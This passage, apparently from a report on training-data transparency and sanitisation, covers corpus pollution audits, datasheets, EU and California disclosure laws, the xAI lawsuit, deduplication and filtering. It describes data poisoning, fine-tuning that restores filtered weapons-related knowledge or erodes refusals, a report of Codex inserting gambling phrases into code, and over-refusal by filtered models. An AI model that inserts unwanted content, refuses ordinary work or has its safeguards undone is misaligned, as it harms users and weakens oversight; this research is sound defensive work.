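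Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, looked for spam in 11 open Chinese corpora. They took a small sample of each and merged characters that often appear together into single tokens. A fine-tuned model then sorted the tokens into normal content and five kinds of pollution, such as pornography and gambling. Pollution ranged from 0.5% in the corpus WuDao to 83.4% in the Chinese part of OSCAR. In samples of Common Crawl itself, it was 34.8% in 2024 and 79.5% in 2026.

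These figures cover only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, so they are not shares of all text. Most ordinary Chinese words are shorter than that, so the method probably gives repeated spam phrases extra weight. The differences between corpora are more informative. Corpora built from trusted Chinese sources or with strict quality filters mostly had less than 1% pollution, though none had zero.

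Neither audit tested whether the bad text changes a model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite users' reports that OpenAI's coding tool Codex inserted Chinese gambling phrases while editing code. The phrases might come from a polluted training corpus, but OpenAI has not released the corpus, so outsiders cannot check.

### What a datasheet can settle

Dodge and colleagues studied ethnic bias in a question-answering model as a possible effect of its pretraining data. They tested UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned version of a model pretrained on C4, with 294,000 questions that each compared two of 15 ethnicities. One question asked which of two women, an Arab and a Jew, was a bad driver. The model had no basis for choosing, but it tended to associate "Jewish" with positive answers and "Arab" with negative ones.

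A datasheet for C4 would answer some of the auditor's questions:

| Datasheet question | Answer for C4 | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| When did the creators collect the data? | April 2019 | Nothing published later can be in the corpus |
| What did they remove? | Text that wasn't English, very short pages and pages with listed words, among others | Hostile pages without those words could remain |
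| Is there offensive material? | Probably some | Very little, since this is true of most web corpora |
| Does the dataset identify groups of people? | No | Nothing about how the pages portray each group |

If the auditor suspected that C4 contained news coverage of an event in 2020, the first answer would rule that out. It would help the payments company less, because a recent crawl also collects old pages. Dodge and colleagues found that C4 included a fair amount of text from 10 to 20 years before the crawl, and tutorials that old could well recommend outdated encryption.

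Dodge and colleagues had to count positive and negative words to find out whether C4 portrays Arabs less favourably than Jewish people, because none of the four answers covers this. In paragraphs that mentioned each group, 73.2% of these words were positive near "Jewish", compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles, at 4.5 percentage points, and absent in *Al Jazeera* articles.

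The corpus and the model therefore leaned the same way, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not prove the corpus caused the model's leaning. The fine-tuning data might also have contributed. A datasheet could not settle the question, which would require retraining on a changed corpus, as with the payments company's outdated encryption.

### Adoption

The largest survey of documentation covers model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, as it stood in October 2022, and found cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models. The paper reports this share as 44.2%, but the counts give 42.8%. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

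Few model cards included much information about data. About three quarters had a section on training, but only a third of those (roughly a quarter of all cards) discussed the training data. Just 17.4% had a section on limitations. Some developers of fine-tuned models used that section to warn that their model might have the same biases as its base model, but they could hardly be more specific without the original corpus.

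Croissant has spread faster. MLCommons counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata in February 2026, and the Open Data Institute (ODI) counts over 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. Much of this growth came from hosting sites adding Croissant to metadata they already held, so the totals don't show that hundreds of thousands of creators have thought about what is in their data.

People have been slower to fill in the parts of dataset documentation that require thought. In 2025 NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, made Croissant files compulsory for its datasets track, but very few authors used the optional responsible AI extension. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that the extension would be compulsory too, and that reviewers would see a flag on any dataset submission without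 it. Documentation is now close to a convention among researchers who submit to that track, but the rules put no pressure on a company that never submits its pretraining corpus.

Gebru and colleagues foresaw that datasheets would take time and that teams would be unlikely to write them unless the work fit their existing routines. They also foresaw that a datasheet could expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. When they tested an early version with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid a separate section on legal and ethical questions. The researchers spread those questions through the other sections and, on lawyers' advice, replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

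The effort of writing datasheets matters even to people who support them. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) includes full datasheets for three popular datasets but uses shorter "data briefs" for the rest, because the full approach did not scale with limited resources. Each new shorter format makes documentation easier to write but harder to compare. Gebru and colleagues accepted this, arguing that no single form would suit every organisation.

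Buyers of electronic components expect a datasheet with each one, and nearly 20,000 experts work on international standards for them. Customers for language models have not demanded similar documentation. MLCommons can publish a documentation format but cannot make companies use it, whereas the European Union now requires developers of general-purpose models to fill in an official template.

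## Laws that require training data summaries

The European Union and California both require AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models that other companies can adapt for many uses. Since 2 August 2025, any company that places a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. Open-source developers must publish one too.

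Companies must write the summaries using a template that the European Commission issued on 24 July 2025. According to its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summaries should help people exercise their legal rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The Commission also hoped they would help companies building on a model judge how diverse its data were, and help researchers study harms linked to the data. But the Act calls for summaries that are "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed", and the Commission limited the required detail partly to protect trade secrets.

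### What the European template requires

The template covers every stage of training and has three parts. In the first, the developer identifies the model and describes its data overall, including the types of content, the languages and the latest date of collection. The developer also ticks one of three boxes for the amount of text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range is wide enough to include both Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens and a corpus 5,000 times smaller.

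The second part covers the sources of the data, and the required detail depends on the type of source.

| Source | What the developer must state | What may stay general or unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" one, with a link | The contents of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Who licensed it and what it contains |
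| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones, if publicly known | The contents of the others |
| Websites the developer crawled | The crawler's name, the dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The remaining websites |
| User data | Whether the developer used any | Which products it came from |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models on the market produced it | Details of models not on the market |
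| Anything else | Whether there is any | A description in the developer's own words |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. A developer that took 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets would have to name any dataset that supplied over 300 billion. It would not have to name a code collection with 137 billion tokens, the amount of GitHub code that the Olmo 3 team started with. Developers also don't have to give each source's share of the mix.

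The list of domain names covers only websites that the developer crawled or paid someone else to crawl. A developer that relies on Common Crawl can name it as a public dataset and list no websites. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% of domain names or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. The Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted website.

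In the third part, developers describe how they removed illegal content and how they respected opt-outs from text and data mining, which EU copyright law permits in many cases unless the owner objects. They do not have to explain how they selected data to improve the model's abilities. Outdated encryption code is not illegal, so the payments company's supplier would not have to disclose whether it had tried to remove any.

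A company that modifies someone else's model may become the legal provider of the modified model. Its summary then covers only the data it added, names the original model, and links to that model's summary if there is one. Any gaps in the original summary therefore remain for users of the modified model.

### Deadlines and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before 2 August 2025. They may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but they must explain why. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

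The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, did not change these dates. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained, before the package was adopted, that this delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The Commission began using those powers in August 2026, as planned.

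### The first summaries

Few developers published summaries before enforcement began. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as a summary under the Act.

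The researchers scored the five documents 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of 242 metrics and gave important questions more weight. Transparency scores measured whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness scores measured whether people could find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
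| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

In reply to one question about whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it followed the relevant laws on personal information.

These scores measure how well developers completed the template, which can differ from how much a reader learns about the data. Bria AI scored 100% for transparency on six of the eight parts assessed, but it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. The second evaluator checked each document together with the first, so the scoring was not independent.

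The large developers began publishing around the enforcement date. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the deadline. The AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and colleagues' research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026) and 80 by early December (*GPAI Training Transparency*). By then, all six large developers whose summaries were missing in January had published at least one, as had Amazon, NVIDIA, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

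None of those six developers scored above C+ on either measure, while the small French developer Pleias earned an A+ on both for one of its summaries. The group also judged that 46 models lacked a required summary, including several from Google and Anthropic. That count is preliminary, partly because it is often unclear which related models a single summary covers.

### One summary compared with the template

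OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026) follows the template's headings closely but is less specific than the template requires.

| What the template requires | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Names of large public datasets, with links | Common Crawl, with no link or dates |
| Whether the developer licensed data from rightsholders, yes or no | "Other", a third option that OpenAI added, with a note about its partnerships |
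| The top 10% of crawled domain names | Kinds of website, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services |
| A general description of the products that supplied user data | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| The AI models that produced synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and third-party models |
| Measures for removing illegal content | Screening that "may include" keyword rules and automated classifiers |

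OpenAI's answer on domain names is the clearest departure. The owner of a patent website cannot tell from it whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on the site's pages. The answer on synthetic data is more useful, because an auditor who knew of a flaw in GPT-5.4 would have a reason to test GPT-6 Astra for it.

In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most developers that used Common Crawl also did not give the version, which outsiders need to work out which pages it contained.

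The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

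Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies but said they included developers that had not published a training data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about security. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine.

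### California's twelve items

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system they make publicly available to Californians. It also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026). The payments company's tool would probably fall outside the law, because only the company's own programmers use it.

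California's law lists twelve items for the summary. Several overlap with the EU template, but California has no official form and does not require a list of websites.

| Item in AB 2013 | Closest requirement in the EU template |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets, and descriptions of most other sources |
| How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose | None |
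| Number of data points, which may be a range | One of three size ranges for each kind of media |
| Types of data points | Types of content |
| Whether any data are under copyright, trademark or patent | How the developer respected copyright opt-outs |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Whether it has licences from rightsholders |
| Whether they include personal information | Whether it used data from users |
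| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | None |
| Any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | Measures on opt-outs and illegal content only |
| When the data were collected, and whether collection continues | Crawling dates and the latest date of collection |
| When the developer first used the datasets | None |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | The same, with the names of the models |

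The item on cleaning is the most relevant to hidden flaws. A developer that filtered insecure code out of its corpus should mention this in California but has no duty to do so in Europe. The California disclosure might still describe the cleaning in only one sentence.

Early disclosures under California's AB 2013 were vague. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes OpenAI's as a list of broad categories, including public internet sources, licensed datasets and user data. Copyright owners cannot tell from this list whether OpenAI used their work. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, but the authorities could enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law.

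### The xAI lawsuit

Elon Musk's xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 to block AB 2013. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and made three constitutional claims.

xAI first argued that the state would be taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It said that its datasets and the way it uses them are trade secrets, whose value depends on nobody else knowing them. It also argued that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and that the law is too vague for companies to know what they must disclose, which would violate the Fourteenth.

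In January 2026, xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in early March because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. As Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out, he did not decide that AB 2013 was constitutional. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* therefore overstates the decision when it describes it as the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

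xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In May it told the court that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Bonta replied in July that the disclosures are commercial speech because they give consumers facts for choosing between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). This classification matters because US courts allow governments more freedom to require factual statements about products than to compel other kinds of speech.

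The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the state in a brief on 22 July. It argued that the law informs users about AI systems and does not appear to place an undue burden on xAI's speech (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which also filed a brief for the state, expected a ruling later in 2026 (CAIDP, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in late October.

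During the appeal, xAI published an EU summary for its model Grok 4.5. Maynard noted on a personal blog that the EU's size ranges are too broad to show how much data xAI used relative to its competitors. xAI can evidently describe its data in general terms without giving away everything of value, but this doesn't settle the case. The EU template specifies which details a company may keep private, while under AB 2013 developers have to work out for themselves how much detail a "high-level summary" needs.

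### Reasons and rights

Orr, who studies how people make datasets, thinks that more detailed lists of contents would still leave out the most important information, which is why the developer included what it did. Those reasons determine whose data the developer uses and whose interests it protects. Developers of web crawlers, for example, decide how to find new pages and which to collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that these choices can favour older, well-connected English-language institutions, but nobody outside the large companies knows how those companies' crawlers work.

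The objection draws on Orr (2024), who interviewed dataset creators and found that datasets reflect their creators' personal judgments and the constraints they work under. Orr adds that documentation tends to make a messy series of decisions look orderly, so readers cannot see that the creators could have chosen differently.

Defenders of the summaries want them for a narrower purpose. Several months before Orr's article, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that copyright owners need to know whether companies respected their preferences, and privacy groups need to know whether a model was trained on sensitive data. A newspaper that has blocked AI crawlers can complain if its domain name appears in a summary, whatever the developer's reasons for using its articles.

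This defence works only if developers name their sources, and large developers mostly haven't. Orr's objection would remain even if they did, because a complete list of websites would not show why a developer used one filter instead of another. AB 2013 goes slightly further by requiring developers to state the purpose of any cleaning. Neither law requires developers to disclose the options they rejected, though the makers of Soofi S voluntarily did so for their data sources.

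### Use to someone auditing a model's behaviour

Both laws would give the payments company a few leads on its outdated encryption. The most useful would be the name of a large public code dataset it could search, such as the NVIDIA collection used for Apertus 1.5 and Soofi S. But developers that rely heavily on public datasets often already disclose the most. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions source code without naming any code dataset.

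The collection dates, like those in a datasheet, can rule out material published later, but they help little with older flaws. The named sources of synthetic data may also suggest what to test, but they don't show that a particular flaw passed from one model to another.

Neither law gives an outsider access to the corpus or requires developers to report insecure code, planted text or overlap with test questions. A brief by AI researchers in the xAI case warned that undisclosed data can conceal "benchmark contamination", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). That is true, but a high-level summary would not normally reveal contamination either, because finding a test question in a corpus requires searching the text.

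*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of mismatch as a gap between a policy's goals and the disclosures it requires. Stricter enforcement would not close the gap for behavioural audits, because even a fully completed EU template leaves out the training text. It would help copyright owners more, since they could at least learn which websites a developer had crawled most heavily.

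The AI Office has more power than outside auditors because, according to the European Commission, it can demand information from developers and request access to models for its own evaluations. It could use those powers to investigate a suspected problem confidentially. When it supervises the summaries, however, it checks whether developers have completed the template properly, not whether specific content was in the training data.

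## Sanitisation and its costs

Developers sanitise a corpus mainly to remove material that is illegal to hold or copy, exposes private details about people, could make a model dangerous or abusive, or, like spam, reduces its performance.

Each aim needs its own filter, because a document can pass on three of these counts and fail on the fourth. A virology paper may be lawful, well written and free of personal details, yet a developer worried about biological weapons might remove it. The code behind the payments company's outdated encryption would probably pass on all four counts unless the developer had written a filter for it.

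### Removing copies

Developers find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint, or hash, of each document and keeping one document per fingerprint. Changing a single character changes the hash, so finding near-copies takes a measure of similarity. The usual choice is Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of short word sequences, often five words long, in two documents. The formula divides the number of sequences the documents share by the number that appear in either one. If two pages each have 1,000 distinct sequences and share 900 of them, the similarity is 900/1,100, or about 0.82.

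A billion documents form about 500 quadrillion pairs, far too many to compare directly. MinHash avoids this. A random function gives every word sequence a number, and the software keeps only the smallest number from each document. Any sequence in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the chance that both documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many functions gives each document a short list of numbers called its signature.

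The software then divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and flags two documents as likely copies if every number matches in at least one band. One band matches with probability Jʳ, so the chance of flagging the pair is:

P = 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

Developers choose the number of bands (b) and the number of hashes in each band (r). FineWeb, a large English web corpus from Hugging Face, used 14 bands of 8. RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus from Abu Dhabi, used 450 bands of 20.

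| Similarity of two documents | Chance of flagging them with 14 bands of 8 | With 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.9 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Both teams could truthfully report that they had removed near-duplicates, but they would treat many moderately similar pages differently.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives memorisation as the reason for removing duplicates, since a model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data. But deduplication does not assess which copy is better, so if an old programming tutorial and its corrected version are near-copies, it may keep the old one. It also misses an insecure passage that programmers have pasted into a thousand otherwise different files, because the whole files are not similar.

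### Blocklists and classifiers

A blocklist contains words or websites that disqualify a document. Most developers use simple rules like this to remove a small amount of harmful content, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). The rules are fast, but they ignore context, which is partly why C4's word list removed so much harmless text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a more careful blocklist for knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract scientific terms from 15,231 papers on sensitive topics, then compared how often each term occurred in those papers and in general biology papers. They kept 6,178 terms for which the sensitive papers supplied at least 40% of the occurrences. Only documents containing at least two of these terms were candidates for removal. The list still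 included ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly".

Classifiers are models that score whole documents. A quality classifier learns from examples of good and bad pages, and a toxicity classifier from examples of abusive and harmless text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a safety classifier on 10,000 web pages that a larger model had scored from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They also had a general language model score each page, and used the higher score. Using the higher score catches more unsafe pages but also flags more safe ones.

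The developer must then choose a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues passed the documents flagged by their blocklist to a classifier that estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The two steps together removed 2.02% of the documents in their midtraining data at a threshold of 0.5, and 4.96% at a threshold of 0.0105.

### Personal data and illegal images

To remove personal data, developers usually search for patterns of characters, such as the @ sign in an email address. They can replace each match with a placeholder or discard the document. The developers of Dolma, the forerunner of Olmo 3's corpus, masked the details in documents with up to five matches and discarded documents with more. Pattern matching works poorly for information without a fixed form. A post that describes someone's illness and names their village may identify them even if it contains no phone number.

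Developers can use hash matching to find illegal images. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so a developer can check for a match without possessing the originals. The lists include exact hashes as well as perceptual ones, which change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Neither kind finds an image that nobody has reported.

LAION, a German nonprofit, released LAION-5B in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion web links to images, with captions. Several developers had already trained image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, on parts of the dataset when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that he suspected 3,226 entries were child abuse material. He had used LAION's safety scores to pick out likely links and run them through a hash-matching service. Outside organisations confirmed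 that 1,008 of the images were abuse material.

LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million, that matched lists from child-protection groups. LAION could not recall the copies that others had downloaded or undo the training of existing models. But Thiel could search the dataset only because LAION had published it. A company that had privately collected images from the same websites might hold the same material, and no outsider could check.

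### Why rare material is hard to remove

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents and 0.01% of them are bad. A developer applies a filter that catches 99% of the bad documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones (its false-positive rate).

| | Bad documents | Good documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 100,000 | 999,900,000 |
| Removed | 99,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Left in | 1,000 | 989,901,000 |

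The filter misses 1,000 bad documents and discards about 10 million good ones. Good documents outnumber bad ones so heavily that they make up 99% of the documents it removes.

A second filter can recover most of the good documents the first one flags. If the developer rechecks everything flagged with a filter that has the same error rates but independent errors, the number of good documents lost falls to about 100,000. But the number of bad documents left in the corpus almost doubles, to 1,990. Real filters tend to make mistakes on the same documents, so the gain would be smaller.

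A 99% reduction that leaves 1,000 documents may be enough if the model needs many examples to learn what they contain. But if an attacker planted the documents, a few hundred may be enough to affect the model.

Filtering removes good documents that resemble its target, so the loss matters even though it amounts to only 1% of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist on a set in which about a third of the documents contained the unwanted knowledge and many of the others were ordinary biology papers. The blocklist flagged 98% of the documents with the unwanted knowledge, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged roughly 13,500 of the 19,521 harmless ones.

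### Different developers, different filters

The developers of three recent models sanitised their pretraining data differently. The Olmo 3 team filtered mainly for quality, while the Apertus team concentrated on opt-outs, licences and personal information. Beam's developers removed sexual content and scrubbed personal data from the whole corpus. They leave "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future versions, and they describe their safety filtering without giving thresholds.

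A corpus that one team has filtered can still contain documents that another team's classifier rates as harmful. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) used the classifier from *Safety Pretraining* to score a 500-billion-token sample of Olmo 3's training mix, which the Olmo 3 team had already filtered. Documents that scored 3 or more were counted as harmful, and they held 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the sample. The Olmo 3 team had not set out to meet that standard, so the result does not mean that its filters failed.

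Outsiders cannot make the comparison for most leading models. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) noted that model documentation still often lacked this information.

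Secrecy about filters also makes misuse harder to detect. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment research, points out that keyword and website filters can easily remove a particular historical event from a corpus. A government or company that filtered a public dataset this way could influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. Publishing the removed text would expose such censorship, but O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text they removed as a precaution.

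### Removing knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model trained without certain knowledge would still lack it after others modified the model. The knowledge included topics such as how viruses become more infectious, and was a relatively harmless stand-in for information that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only the data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data with more science and instructions. To keep these totals equal, the filtered models repeated a small part of the remaining text. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. Building and running the full two-step filter took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

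A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test just by picking the longest answer, which could have hidden the effect. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

| Filtering | Sensitive biology, multiple choice | Sensitive biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
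|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added for midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the models rated answers separately, filtering reduced their scores to about the level of guessing. General ability hardly changed. Two of the filtered models improved slightly, but mostly on a single test of predicting a passage's last word, so this is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the score fell from 44.9% to 43.2% with the blocklist alone, but was 44.8% when the classifier kept some of the midtraining documents from being removed.

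The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of sensitive biology papers for up to 10,000 steps. In earlier work, safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training safeguards tested alongside them. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics after pretraining.

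This is close to the test the payments company would need, in which models differ only in their pretraining data and then receive identical fine-tuning. It shows that a difference in pretraining data can outlast a large amount of later training. But the difference here was a gap in knowledge, which may last longer than an unwanted habit because fine-tuning can fill a gap only if it supplies the missing facts.

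Filtering did not stop the models from answering questions when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, so a model with a search tool could look up what had been filtered out of its training data. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a passage in the prompt. Anyone able to run 10,000 steps of fine-tuning could also run more. The researchers suggest that good data would be harder to obtain, since the test and its accompanying papers cost over $200,000 to produce. Their models were also small by current standards, and multiple-choice questions do not measure the ability to carry out an attack.

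Results elsewhere are mixed. *Open Technical Problems* cites a finding that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. Developers of biological models still rely on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data, and the makers of ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins.

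### Removing single words

Filtering whole documents discards useful text when only a sentence is unwanted, and it misses unwanted sentences in documents that otherwise look harmless. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to keep models from learning it while still letting them learn related subjects such as biology.

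Their classifier read the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security. They then tried two ways of filtering. In "loss masking", the model still reads a medical token but never learns to predict it. This changes the next-token loss to:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ mₜ · log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The new term mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. Apertus's Goldfish loss is similar but picks its tokens at random. In "removal", a placeholder replaces the medical token, so the model never sees it.

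Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the filtering's effect by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model with token removal, it would need less than one 7,000th of the computation used to train the filtered model. For document filtering, it would need about one 30th. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, which is encouraging for larger models, though leading models have far more than 1.8 billion parameters.

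The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects. Filtering was also harder to reverse than "unlearning", in which developers try to erase knowledge from a finished model. At the largest size, restoring medical ability took 13 times as much fine-tuning data after token removal as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

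A model may still learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its pretraining data, depending on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

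The researchers think the model learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why its control was coarse, since the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Distinguishing words by familiarity would not work for toxicity, because an insult usually consists of words the model has seen in harmless contexts.

Developers also have to filter from the start. *DETER* (2026), which studies another way to suppress knowledge during pretraining, notes that Rathi and Radford found masking less effective when it began late.

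### Removing toxic text

Removing toxic text from pretraining data has sometimes made models less safe. Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of a web corpus, taught each model to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
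|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same safe text, plus riskier text rewritten to explain its dangers | 33.6% |
| As above, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| As above, plus lessons on why some content is harmful | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest text raised the success rate by five percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the model never having seen harmful text and so not learning how to respond to it. But the filter removed even mildly sensitive pages, so the narrower range of text may also have harmed the model. The result is therefore weak evidence about filters that remove only the worst pages.

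Immediately after safety training, all the models tested refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared only after the models were trained on mathematics problems unrelated to safety. A test before that step would have missed the effect of the pretraining data, which matters for anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and deliberately added toxic text. They mixed posts from 4chan, an online forum known for extreme content, into C4 in different proportions, up to 25% of the data. They kept the amount of C4 constant so that any harm could not come from a loss of clean text. They trained two models of about a billion parameters on each mixture.

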